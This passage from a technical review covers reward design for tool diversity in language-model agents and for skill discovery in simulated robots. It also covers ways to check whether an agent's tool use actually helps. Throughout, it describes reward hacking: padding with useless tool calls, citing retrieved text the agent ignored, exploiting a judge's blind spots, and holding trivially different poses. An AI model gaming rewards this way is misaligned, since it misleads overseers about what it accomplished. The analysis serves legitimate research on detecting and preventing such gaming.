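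The paper also reports no figure for the judge's accuracy. The experiment required the judge to recognise that a maths problem doesn't need a web search, which is easy. Deciding whether the research assistant needed both web search and news search would be much harder. The judge sees the question, the tool's name and the text of the call, but not the earlier calls or their results, so it could approve the same search ten times. Its instructions count double-checking and simple arithmetic as unnecessary and define necessity by what a competent model could do, so a weaker agent that needs the calculator would lose reward for using it.

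Even a poor judge can discourage useless calls. With a bonus of 0.1 per distinct tool and a penalty of 0.5, a useless call loses reward on average if the judge catches more than one in five. False alarms are the greater danger. If the judge wrongly flags one in ten useful calls, the penalty reduces the average reward for a useful call by 0.05. Without a bonus, the agent would do better to skip any call that raises its success rate by less than five percentage points. If the judge regularly misses some kind of useless call, the agent will tend to learn to make such calls during training.

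### Rewarding the use of what a tool returned

An agent can call the right tool for the question and still ignore the result. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking, which it defines as earning a high reward through properly formatted calls and correct answers when the agent's reasoning does not causally depend on what the tools return. The paper considers only retrieval tools, because an agent can more easily pretend to have used a document than the output of a calculation.

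The paper's example is DeepResearcher, an existing agent rewarded for correct answers and proper formatting. After retraining with the same retrieval tools as the paper's own agent, it made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which reads the pages that a search finds. On five of seven question sets, the retrained agent was less accurate than the original, which had fewer tools.

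Ma and colleagues treat this collapse as a sign of tool-call hacking, but an agent could rely almost entirely on web search and still make good use of the results. A better sign is that when they replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content", DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information. They print one such case and call it typical, but don't report how often it happened.

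Their remedy gives every retrieved item an identifier. After each call, the agent has to state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the items that helped. The reward for a correctly formatted episode is the average of three parts:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{pert}} + R_{\text{ans}}}{3}$$

$R_{\text{cite}}$ is the average score across statements, where each valid statement scores 1 and each invalid one scores −1. A statement is valid if the items it cites exist, and if the agent cites something when it has called the result helpful and nothing when it hasn't.

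$R_{\text{pert}}$ tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. The training program picks one step and, if the agent called the result helpful, replaces the cited text with something irrelevant. The reward is how far the probability that the agent says "helpful" then falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, and no drop gives no reward. If the agent called the result unhelpful, the program instead inserts a plausible, relevant passage and rewards a rise in the same probability.

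$R_{\text{ans}}$ combines two scores from another language model, one for whether the cited evidence supports the answer and one for whether the answer is correct. The evidence score has more weight at first, and the weight gradually shifts to the correctness score as the agent's accuracy improves.

The table compares the trained agent with DeepResearcher when both had the same tools. A language model marked the answers.

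| Questions | DeepResearcher, same tools | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 67.4% | 78.0% |
| Natural Questions | 58.7% | 67.2% |
| MuSiQue | 26.5% | 34.1% |

The *Proof-of-Use* agent also did better on biomedical questions with a search tool it had not seen in training, scoring 45.6 against 37.1 on one set. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered its score only to 43.9. Its reward does not favor variety, yet the agent spread its calls more evenly across the tools and changed the mix with the type of question. Part of its advantage could come from the GPT-5 worked examples it first trained on. But imitation alone did not produce the advantage, because a version trained only on those examples scored 45.5% on HotpotQA.

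Some useless calls would still earn reward, because the test measures the agent's opinion of the evidence, not whether the answer would have been worse without it. For example, if web search has already found the export figure, a news search that finds it again is redundant. But the agent can truthfully call the second result helpful and cite it, and its verdict will change when the program corrupts the text.

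The formula also contains a hidden bonus for using tools. An agent that answers without any call gets no marks for citations, while one that opens a random PDF and correctly labels it unhelpful gets full marks, which adds a third of a point to its reward. It can earn more if it changes its verdict when the program plants a relevant passage. When the agent can answer a question from memory, this strongly encourages it to make at least one trivial call. The designer could remove the bonus by giving no credit for "unhelpful" verdicts, but the agent might then learn to label everything helpful.

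A breadth bonus could use the method by counting a tool only if the agent cites its result and the verdict passes the test. This would exclude the random PDF but not the redundant news search.

### Testing a skill on other tasks

Running tasks with and without a skill is the most direct way to find out what it contributes. *SKILLMASTER* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that manages its own library of written advice. After each episode, the agent can propose a new entry, revise an existing one or leave the library alone. The reward is for these edits, not for using the entries.

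To value an edit, the training program chooses four related tasks, called probes, and runs each with the old library and with the edited one. A failed run scores 0. A successful one scores $1 + (M - \text{steps})/M$, where $M$ is the maximum number of steps, so quicker solutions score more. If $\delta_i$ is the change in score on probe $i$, the edit earns

$$R_{\text{utility}} = \bar{\delta} + 0.3\,\frac{w - \ell}{4}$$

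where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average change, $w$ the number of probes that improved and $\ell$ the number that got worse. The second term makes the reward depend less on a single lucky probe.

Suppose the limit is 50 steps. With the edit, one probe that had failed now succeeds in 20 steps, which adds 1.6. Another takes 25 steps instead of 30, which adds 0.1. The third doesn't change, and the fourth takes 30 steps instead of 20, which subtracts 0.2. The average change is 0.375 and the second term adds 0.075, so the edit's reward is 0.45. During training, the program keeps an edit only if its reward is positive.

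This handles near-copies without requiring a definition of similarity. If the library already contains a piece of advice, repeating it in other words should not change the agent's results on the probes, so the copy scores about zero. The agent also gains nothing from describing an entry misleadingly, unless the description improves the agent's performance.

The trained agent completed 98.7% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The best earlier method in the comparison, in which an outside model writes the skills, completed 89.9%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the trained agent succeeded 82.0% of the time, compared with 72.7%. The gain was much smaller on questions that require searching, where it scored 48.0%, compared with 47.1%. Removing the probe reward lowered performance in ALFWorld and WebShop, and random probes worked worse than related ones. In ALFWorld,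 the probes made each training step take 31.9% longer.

During training in ALFWorld, the library grew from 58 to 118 entries. The agent proposed or revised an entry after almost 19% of episodes at the start and 2.3% by the end. It apparently learned to stop adding entries once there was little to gain, which a bonus for library size would have discouraged.

The method's main weakness is that a useless edit will sometimes look helpful on four probes by chance, because an agent can take different steps each time it attempts the same task. Such an edit earns about zero reward on average, but its reward could be positive almost half the time, and the program would then keep it. After training, there are no probes, and the agent saves every valid edit it makes. The method also requires information about which tasks are related, and Yang, Piao and colleagues used the benchmarks' own categories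 for this.

Removing or adding skills one at a time can also hide what they contribute. If web search and news search can both find the export figure, removing either makes no difference, so neither appears to contribute. If a PDF reader and the translator are useful only together, adding either alone appears worthless.

A designer could apply the same idea to a single tool call by removing the tool's result and rerunning the rest of the episode. About eight reruns of each version would be enough to detect a call that raises the success rate from 20% to 80%. Reliably detecting a difference between 75% and 80% would take more than 500 reruns of each version, for every call. The test is therefore practical as a training reward for large contributions but not for small ones.

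### Learning from task outcomes alone

Shi and colleagues avoid both probes and bonuses. Every reward in *Skill1*, the method with a library of up to 5,000 entries, comes from whether the agent solved its task. Each entry $s$ has a running success score $U(s)$. After an attempt with outcome $r$, which is 1 or 0, the program updates the score of every entry that the agent's search retrieved:

$$U(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,U(s) + \alpha r$$

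where $\alpha$ sets how quickly old results fade. The agent ranks the retrieved entries before choosing one, and it earns more the better its ranking agrees with these scores. When the library is full, the program deletes the entry with the lowest combination of success score and frequency of use.

*Skill1* solved 97.5% of tasks in ALFWorld and 82.9% in WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for ordinary GRPO with the same base model and no library. Shi and colleagues report that the agent's choice of entries, its success in using them and the quality of the library improved together during training, and that removing any one of the reward signals made all three worse. An agent can thus learn to use a library of skills better without a bonus for using many of them. The agent may not have used a wider range of skills, though, because all three measures could also improve if it relied on a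 few dependable entries.

The results are close to those of *SKILLMASTER*, which did slightly better in ALFWorld and slightly worse in WebShop. The comparison isn't controlled, because *SKILLMASTER* gave its agent 58 entries and worked examples from Claude before reinforcement learning, while *Skill1* started with an empty library. Still, the similar results cast doubt on whether the extra runs justify the added compute on these benchmarks.

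The success score in *Skill1* is a weaker measure of contribution than a probe. An entry's score rises whenever the search returns it for a task that the agent then solves, even if the agent chose another entry. An entry that is often returned for easy tasks will therefore score well even if it doesn't help. The agent has little reason to exploit this, because it isn't rewarded for the number of entries it uses.

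### Choosing a check, or dropping the bonus

If a check for contribution worked perfectly, the breadth bonus would often be redundant. Suppose the translator raises the assistant's success rate from 60% to 90% on questions about foreign documents. Calling the translator then already raises the average reward for correctness by 0.3, so a bonus of another 0.1 will rarely change what the assistant learns to do.

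A bonus matters more early in training, when the agent uses the translator too clumsily to benefit from it. A strict check would reject those early calls, even though the bonus is meant largely to encourage skills that don't work yet. One possible solution is to encourage exploration for a limited time and then reward only results. This worked for the entropy term in *Diversity Over Frequency*, although that term encouraged varied text rather than varied tools.

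The remaining reason to keep a bonus is that using many skills might help the agent on new tasks. None of these checks measures that directly. The probes in *SKILLMASTER* come closest, but they belong to the same category as the task that prompted the edit.

The table lists the setting where each check is most practical. Dropping the bonus is better when the agent already uses the tools it needs, or when no practical check would catch the likely padding. It is also better once most training groups contain only correct answers, because GRPO then gives even a small bonus a large influence.

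| Setting | Suitable approach | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tasks come in groups, and skills are reusable code | Reward reuse in a later successful task, as Wang and colleagues do | The agent reuses trivial functions |
| Each question has sub-tasks with known answers | Score sub-tasks solved against calls made, as Tian and colleagues do | The agent skips useful checks, and a large breadth bonus can still make padding pay |
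| Useless calls are easy to recognise from the question | Penalise calls that a judge finds unnecessary, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues do | The judge approves repeated calls, or the agent stops calling useful tools |
| Tools retrieve documents that the agent can cite | Reward verdicts that depend on the evidence, as Ma and colleagues do | Redundant sources pass, and one trivial call can still pay |
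| The agent edits a skill library, and related tasks are cheap to run | Test each edit on probe tasks, as Yang, Piao and colleagues do | Useless edits pass by luck |
| The reward for solving tasks already leads the agent to use the skills it needs | Drop the breadth bonus and learn from outcomes, as Shi and colleagues do | The agent may settle on a few dependable skills |
| Nearly all training answers are correct, or no check is affordable | Drop the breadth bonus | The agent may never try tools that only new tasks would require |

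## Skills the agent invents for itself

Skill discovery has no task reward, so the diversity reward alone has to make the agent learn a different behaviour for each of its codes. Most of the experiments use simulated robots, such as the four-legged Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions.

### How DIAYN works

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, introduced a widely copied method called DIAYN. It repeats these steps:

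1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a code $z$ at random. Every code is equally likely.
2. The policy receives the code along with the state, and keeps the same code for the whole episode.
3. After each action, a second network called the discriminator looks at the new state and gives each code a probability, $q(z \mid s)$, of being the one in use.
4. The agent earns $r = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code in step 1.
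5. The program updates the policy to earn more and the discriminator to guess better.

Training the two networks together amplifies small differences between codes. If the robot happens to lean left slightly more often under one code, the discriminator can learn to associate leaning left with that code, and the policy then gets more reward by leaning further. The discriminator is given states, not actions, because an action that changes nothing in the environment shouldn't count as a difference.

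An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, also learned how often to draw each code. It drew the most distinctive skills more and more often, so the others got little training, and it soon used only a handful. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this by fixing the probabilities to be equal. They compare the two methods by the exponential of the entropy of the codes, which is the effective number of skills at order 1. With equal probabilities, this number always equals the number of codes, even if every code produces the same behaviour, so it shows that all the skills get trained but not that they differ.

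### From mutual information to the reward

The reward comes from a quantity called mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For states $S$ and codes $Z$, it is

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees the state, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Writing both as averages gives

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)\right]$$

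Here $p(z \mid s)$ is the true probability that code $z$ led to state $s$. Calculating it requires averaging over every state and skill, so DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate $q(z \mid s)$ instead. The expression inside the brackets then becomes the agent's reward. In any state, the average of $\ln p(z \mid s) - \ln q(z \mid s)$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions and is never negative. The average reward therefore can't exceed the mutual information. Training the discriminator narrows the gap, and training the policy raises the reward.

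DIAYN's full objective also favours random actions:

$$\mathcal{F} = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the action $A$ given the state and code. Eysenbach and colleagues give it a weight of 0.1. They reason that a skill that acts randomly must stay far from the other skills to remain recognisable, because otherwise its random actions would carry it into states where the discriminator confuses it with another skill.

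### Why standing still can earn the full reward

With eight equally likely codes, $-\ln p(z)$ is $\ln 8$, or about 2.08. The other part of the reward, $\ln q(z \mid s)$, is at most zero, so the agent can earn at most 2.08 per step. If the discriminator can only guess, it gives the right code a probability of 1/8 and the agent earns nothing. If that probability is 0.5, the agent earns 1.39, and at 0.99 it earns 2.07.

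Suppose Ant stands still under every code, with one knee bent by 0 degrees for the first code, 1 degree for the second, and so on up to 7 degrees for the eighth. A person would hardly see the difference, but the simulator reports joint angles exactly, so a discriminator could learn to identify the code with 99% confidence. The eight poses would then earn 2.07 per step, while running in eight different directions could earn at most 2.08.

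The poses could even earn more than running over a whole episode. In a 200-step episode, a robot that needs two steps to reach its pose collects a total reward of about 410 over the remaining 198 steps. If running robots look alike for their first 20 steps and are perfectly recognisable afterwards, they collect about 374. Poses are also much easier to learn than running.

Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures*, give a simpler example in a grid maze. One set of four skills visits four squares in total, one per skill. Another set visits eight squares, with each skill dividing its time equally between two. The mutual information is

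$$\ln 4 - \ln 1 = \ln 4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 8 - \ln 2 = \ln 4$$

The second set covers twice as many squares but gets the same score, because the extra variety within each skill cancels the extra variety overall. The score would still be the same if each skill covered a hundred squares of its own. Le Tolguenec and colleagues respond by steering each skill towards states that earlier policies rarely visited and that the other skills are unlikely to reach. Their objective is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information.

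The term in DIAYN's objective that favors random actions is meant to break such ties. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that skills can differ just enough to be told apart without being meaningfully diverse. They prove that in gridworlds, the best solution to their full objective divides all the squares evenly among the skills. They also report that the HalfCheetah robot learned to run and flip, and that the Ant robot learned to jump and to walk along curved paths, though never in a straight line.

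Later tests were less favourable. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found that DIAYN mostly taught Ant to hold different postures on the spot. In both Ant and HalfCheetah, the average difference between the first and last states of an episode was smaller for DIAYN than for a policy that acted at random. The same was true of DADS, another method based on mutual information. A controller built from either method's skills also got worse at jumping hurdles as skill discovery went on, which suggests that longer training made the skills more static.

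The two papers used different settings. For Ant, the later one mostly used continuous codes and automatically adjusted the weight on random actions. DIAYN can therefore produce movement in some settings, but its objective doesn't require it.

### LSD pays for distance

The simplest fix is to show the discriminator only the robot's position on the floor. Bending a knee then earns no reward, and the robot has to travel to make its code recognisable. But the designer has to know in advance that position is what matters, and the robot is no longer rewarded for learning flips or turns.

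Park and colleagues instead change what the agent earns. Their method, LSD, learns a map $\phi$ that turns each state into a point in a small space, often a plane, and treats the code as a direction in that space. At each step the agent earns

$$r = \left(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\right)^\top z$$

which is how far the step moved it in the direction of its code, multiplied by the code's length. On its own, this would leave the old loophole open, because the map could place two nearly identical poses a mile apart. LSD therefore requires that

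$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le \|x - y\|$$

for every pair of states. Two points on the map can never be further apart than the states they represent. If the code has length 1, changing the state by 0.1 earns at most 0.1, while changing it by 10 can earn up to 10.

The rewards over an episode add up to $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^\top z$. As with Ng and colleagues' shaping rewards, moving back and forth earns nothing apart from the effect of discounting. Unlike shaping, LSD doesn't cancel the total at the end, because distance is meant to change which policy is best.

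With this reward, Ant travelled far from its starting point in almost every direction. It covered more ground than it did with any other method compared, including versions of DIAYN and DADS that used only Ant's position to tell skills apart.

Park and colleagues also found a way an agent could cheat their reward when the codes are separate labels. Eight labels are usually written as lists of eight numbers, with a 1 in a different place in each list and 0 everywhere else. An agent could then run to the same distant spot under every code. If the map records the whole distance in the first number, the agent earns that distance whenever it draws the first code, or an eighth of it on average, without any diversity. They fix this by replacing each 0 with −1/7. The eight codes then add up to zero, so an agent that does the same thing under every code earns zero on average. With 16 labels written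 in the corresponding way, Ant learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

How well LSD works depends on its measure of distance. The measure weights every state variable equally, so the units matter, and the states were rescaled for this reason in the LSD experiments. A larger problem is that when a robot arm shares its environment with an object, moving the arm changes the state so much that the agent can earn a high reward without touching the object.

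### CSD pays for changes that are hard to make

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that LSD and DIAYN both taught a simulated arm to move its gripper around and ignore the object on the table. LSD had seemed to handle such objects in its original paper, but only because the researchers had based its skill reward on the object's position alone.

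Their method, CSD, keeps LSD's reward but replaces the distance in the constraint. It trains a model to predict the next state from the current one, using the agent's own recent behaviour, and sets

$$d(s, s') = (s' - \mu(s))^\top\, \Sigma(s)^{-1} (s' - \mu(s))$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the predicted next state and $\Sigma(s)$ describes how much the next state usually varies. For a single quantity, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the prediction. Suppose the gripper's position typically varies by 1 centimetre per step and the object's by only 0.1. An unexpected movement of 1 centimetre then counts as 1 for the gripper and 100 for the object.

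The distance also changes as the agent learns. In a simulated kitchen, the agent first received a large reward for moving a sliding cabinet door. Once it could do this reliably, the movement was no longer unusual and earned less reward, so the agent turned to lifting a kettle and opening a microwave. With 16 skills, CSD completed an average of 10 of the kitchen's 13 tasks at least once, compared with four for DIAYN, two for LSD and none for DADS. In the tests with a single object, rescaling LSD's state didn't produce similar results, so the learned distance did more than correct the units.

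But a change can be rare without being useful. CSD would reward an agent for knocking a kettle onto the floor if that was harder than moving the arm, and it would give no preference to putting the kettle on the stove. Park and colleagues also say that CSD may miss skills that involve slow movement, because it still favours large changes. They did not test it on camera images, where the number of pixels that change is a poor measure of how much has happened.

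### METRA counts the steps between states

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measure the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. This doesn't depend on whether the state is a list of joint angles or a picture. METRA maximises the same expected total reward as LSD, but with a different limit on the map:

$$\|\phi(s) - \phi(s')\| \le 1$$

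where $s$ and $s'$ are any two states one step apart. Nobody has to calculate the number of steps between distant states. If each step can move the agent by at most 1 on the map, two states that are $n$ steps apart can't be more than $n$ apart on the map.

This makes the reward for holding a pose very small. With a code of length 1, a robot that reaches a pose in three steps and holds it for the rest of a 200-step episode earns at most 3, while one that travels steadily away from the start could earn up to 200.

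Mutual information measures the link between states and codes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which doesn't depend on how far apart the states are. METRA's objective approximates a measure that uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which is how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into another. This measure keeps growing as skills move apart, even after a discriminator could tell them apart perfectly. LSD approximates the same measure, but with the ordinary distance between states rather than the number of steps between them.

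Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods. Only METRA learned to move around in varied ways from camera images alone in two environments, one with a four-legged robot and the other with a humanoid. The floors were coloured so that the robots could work out where they were. Methods that reward an agent for any unfamiliar state did badly even when they had the exact joint angles of Ant, another simulated four-legged robot, because an agent can try practically endless combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

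METRA's distance can't reflect that some actions are hard to undo. Falling over may take five steps and getting up fifty, but distance on the map is the same in both directions, so METRA has to use the smaller number. The distance also doesn't measure how the robot moves. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that METRA mostly taught a four-legged robot to roll.

Rolling might not be the best behaviour under METRA's objective. If running reaches the same place in fewer steps, METRA's distance to that place is the smaller number of steps, and an agent that runs for the whole episode can earn more reward by going further. The agent may have learned to roll first and never discovered how to run. But if the two were equally fast, METRA's objective would not favour running.

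### Asking people and language models what matters

Kim and colleagues use videos to add human judgement to METRA. They train a network to distinguish four videos of behaviour they want from four of behaviour they don't, then multiply METRA's reward at each step by the network's estimate of how likely the step is to belong to the first group. With videos of running as the good examples and random movement as the bad ones, the four-legged robot ran upright and covered more ground than with METRA alone. Because the network is trained on only eight videos, an agent might find movements unlike any of them that the network wrongly scores as desirable.

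Language can convey similar guidance. In Rho, Li and colleagues' *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024), or LGSD, a fixed program first turns the robot's state into a sentence, and a large language model then describes the state according to the designer's instructions. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, $e(s)$, and the distance between two states is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists:

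$$d_{\text{lang}}(s, s') = 1 - \frac{e(s)^\top e(s')}{\|e(s)\|\,\|e(s')\|}$$

In LGSD, a step can move the agent no farther on the map than the distance between the descriptions before and after the step. If the description doesn't change, that distance is zero and the agent gets no reward.

The designer can therefore use the instructions to hide differences they consider unimportant. In one example, the language model describes only the distance between a robot arm and an object until the arm reaches it, and then only how far the object has moved, so the robot gains nothing by waving its arm elsewhere. In another, the robot learned to move a banana and a tin of meat but left two inedible objects alone. Rho and colleagues report that their method produced more diverse skills than five earlier methods in tests with robot arms.

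With LGSD, the loophole is in the instructions given to the language model. If they don't mention a cup beside the banana, the robot can knock the cup over without changing the description. The language model may also describe two states very differently when the difference doesn't matter to the designer, and the agent would then earn reward for that difference. VendiRL's similarity function has the same weakness.

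Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask people for labels during training. Their method, SRSD, appeared in April 2026. A person watches short clips of the agent and assigns each one to a category such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and the agent's reward becomes

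$$r = r_{\text{exp}} + r_{\text{div}} + w\, r_{\text{rel}}$$

The first term rewards exploring unfamiliar states, and the second rewards behaviour that matches the agent's code. The relevance reward $r_{\text{rel}}$ is the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the intended category. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and about −0.69 when it is one half. Its weight $w$ starts at 0 and grows to 1 as people use up a fixed budget of labels.

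An agent could still earn the relevance reward by always performing behaviors from the easiest category. SRSD prevents this by reserving part of each code for the name of a category and dividing the codes equally among the categories. An agent given a code marked "jumping" then earns little relevance reward for running.

Labels also work better than asking people which of two clips they prefer when the goal is a varied set of skills. Hussonnois and colleagues show that as the number of categories grows, the chance that a comparison reveals anything about a relevant category falls proportionally, while the chance for a label stays about the same. In their tests, HalfCheetah learned to run forward and do backflips, and the method improved performance on later tasks.

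The experiments used simulated labels, so they don't show how well the method works when human labellers disagree or lose concentration. The number of relevant categories is fixed before training, so a useful behaviour nobody expected may count as irrelevant. Labelling during training gives people a chance to reject a behaviour that the network misclassifies, but only until the labelling budget runs out.

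### Paying for diversity only when the task succeeds

When there is a task, a designer can require success as well as diversity. Two earlier methods, SMERL and DGPO, add a diversity reward once the agent's task reward passes a threshold. Kim and colleagues tested both using their video network to provide the task reward, and the robots mostly stood upright near the starting point. They suggest this happened because both methods rely on mutual information. If so, the threshold didn't help because the diversity reward was still easy to satisfy.

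Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoDemo*, use METRA's reward instead. This is a different Park from the one who led the work on LSD, CSD and METRA. Their paper, from October 2026, trains an agent in simulation to produce varied examples of a task, which a second robot policy then learns to imitate. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, y\,\left(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\right)^\top z$$

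minus a penalty for unsafe contact. Here $y$ is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on diversity. When the researchers removed $y$, the diversity reward overwhelmed the task reward and the agent never learned the task.

The four test tasks were putting a banana in a bowl, stacking cubes, and fitting two kinds of peg into a board. The agent started with 20 human demonstrations of a task. It first began each attempt near the end of a demonstration, where success was easy, and moved to earlier starting points as it improved. It then produced 3,000 successful examples for the second policy to imitate.

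| Where the second policy was tested | Strongest competing method | DiscoDemo |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 40% | 62% |
| Real robot | 39% | 78% |

These are average success rates over the four tasks, and the real-robot figures come from 20 attempts per task with one trained policy. The competing methods differ from DiscoDemo in more than diversity, so the closest comparison is with the same agent trained at $\alpha = 0$. That agent found a quick, direct solution, but the policy that imitated it succeeded less often, apparently because the policy had few examples to follow once it strayed from that path.

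As $\alpha$ rose, the examples kept getting more varied, but the second policy's average success peaked at an intermediate $\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ ranged from 0.1 to 1 depending on the task, so a designer can't just reuse the best value from another task.

An agent can meet the success condition and still earn reward for movement that doesn't help with the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arm that moves one unit in its code's direction and returns 50 steps later keeps about 0.4 of the reward for that movement. But DiscoDemo's examples were short, and the policies trained on them finished almost as quickly as the fastest competitors, so long detours were probably uncommon.

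Park and colleagues discarded successful attempts as unsafe if they involved too much contact or force. Of the successful banana attempts, 31% passed this check without the contact penalty and 50% passed with it. So even a reward that counts diversity only in successful attempts can produce many examples that the designer has to throw away.

### How far this resembles trivial tool calls

Learning eight barely different poses is much like making eight one-off tool calls. In both cases, the agent is rewarded if a program can tell its skills apart, and it does as little as possible to meet that condition. If the research assistant learned skills with DIAYN and the discriminator received its answers as input, the assistant could earn the full reward by ending its answers with a different punctuation mark for each code.

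The comparison is limited because a robot in pure skill discovery has no task. With the research assistant, a designer can remove a call to the translator and check whether the answer gets worse, but the robot has no result to compare. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards also doesn't apply until someone specifies a true reward. The poses completely satisfy the written objective, so calling them reward hacking requires knowing what else the designer wanted.

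Eysenbach and colleagues said they wanted skills that explore large parts of the environment and help with later tasks, and static poses clearly do neither. For a designer who wanted a robot to signal eight messages by its posture, the same poses would be a good result if people could tell them apart.

Designers also disagree about more energetic behaviour. Kim and colleagues treat backflips as unsafe and use videos to discourage them, whereas Hussonnois and colleagues present HalfCheetah's backflip as one of the relevant skills their method found.

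## Checking whether a trained agent's breadth is real

After training, it is easy to count the tools that the research assistant calls, but harder to tell how many of them help it answer questions. A designer can check in this order, starting with the steps that need the least computation:

1. Plot the number of distinct skills, the calls per episode and the success rate over the course of training.
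2. Read a random sample of calls.
3. Blank, corrupt or remove each skill's output and rerun the episodes.
4. Count the skills again, keeping only those whose removal lowers success.
5. Train another agent without the bonus and compare the two.

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from models that use a cropping tool or a code interpreter to answer questions about images, and none of these models received a breadth bonus.

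### Training curves

The clearest warning sign is that breadth keeps rising while success does not. If the number of calls rises too, the agent is more likely to be padding, because swapping one tool for another needs no extra calls. The tool-use bonus in *Diversity Over Frequency* similarly raised tool use far more than accuracy.

Even if breadth and success rise together, the extra tools may have nothing to do with the improvement. The designer can check by also plotting the same agent's success without tools. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* for two models learning to crop and enlarge images, testing each every 80 training steps. Both models became more accurate, but most of the improvement also appeared when they had no tool. By the paper's measure, changes in the tool's effect made up 30% of the total change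 for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL had practised with the tool before, and its advantage from having it shrank during training.

The gap between the two curves can also hide a lot. Let $F$ be the questions that the agent gets wrong without tools and $S$ the ones it gets right. Then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}} = P(F)\,P(\text{right with tools} \mid F) - P(S)\,P(\text{wrong with tools} \mid S)$$

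The first term covers answers that tools correct, and the second covers answers that tools make wrong. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured both for DeepEyesV2, the model that Hong and colleagues trained, and for a similar model, Thyme. On problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, having tools corrected 9.3% of the answers and made 9.4% wrong. The figures for Thyme were 4.5% and 4.0%. The tools helped on some problems and hurt on others, but a designer who saw only the near-zero difference might conclude that they had no effect.

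### Reading a sample of calls

The sample has to be random, because striking examples reveal little about how common padding is. It should also include enough calls to each tool, since a simple random sample of the assistant's calls might consist mostly of web searches. If 30 out of 100 randomly chosen calls are useless, the true share is probably between about 22% and 40%, which is precise enough to decide whether to continue to the more demanding steps.

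Some useless calls are obvious to a reader. Guo and colleagues describe a model that had to identify the material of a glove in a photograph. The model wrote code that only reloaded and displayed the same photograph, and then answered. The log records this as a successful run of the code interpreter.

Reading can also show that a model fails to call a tool when it should. Ma, Zhang and colleagues looked at questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training, both with and without the tool. Two of them labelled 100 cases in which the model had not called the tool, and judged that it should have called it in 82. They also labelled all 99 cases in which the model had called the tool. It had cropped the wrong area in 52 and the right area in 47. In 37 of those 47, the crop contained enough evidence but the model still answered wrongly.

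Including questions that need no tool helps show whether an agent is padding its tool use. An assistant that calls a translation tool when asked for the capital of France is almost certainly padding. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has 250 questions that need no tool and 750 that need one, and it reports the rate of unnecessary calls separately from the rate of skipped calls.

### Blanking, corrupting and removing

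The designer can test the translator in three ways, each of which measures something different: returning an empty result when the assistant calls it, returning a plausible wrong translation, or removing the translator altogether.

Blanking a tool's results tests whether the model needs the information in them. Guo and colleagues blanked the results of DeepEyesV2's code and let the model finish its answers. Accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 87.1% on a benchmark of questions about charts, and rose from 82.2% to 83.8% on one about finding small details in images. On a set of maths problems it fell from 52.2% to 48.0%, so the results mattered there.

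The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping the results but deleting the messages in which the model had called the tool. Accuracy on the maths problems fell to 40.2%, below the 48.6% the model scored without tools. The model still had every result, so the unfamiliar format probably caused much of the drop. A fall in success after an intervention therefore does not always mean that the tool supplied something useful.

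Removing a tool carries a similar risk if the agent's instructions still mention it. In a test by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL scored 61.2% with its cropping tool and 53.0% without it. When the instructions described the tool but the model could not run it, the model scored 40.0%. A designer who used 40.0% as the baseline would credit the tool with 21 percentage points instead of 8.

Corrupting a tool's result tests whether the assistant trusts the tool, not whether it needs it. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 calls in which a tool gave a wrong result and the model could already answer correctly. After seeing the wrong result, the model switched to a wrong answer in 13.9% of them, so the corruption lowered success even though the model hadn't needed the tool.

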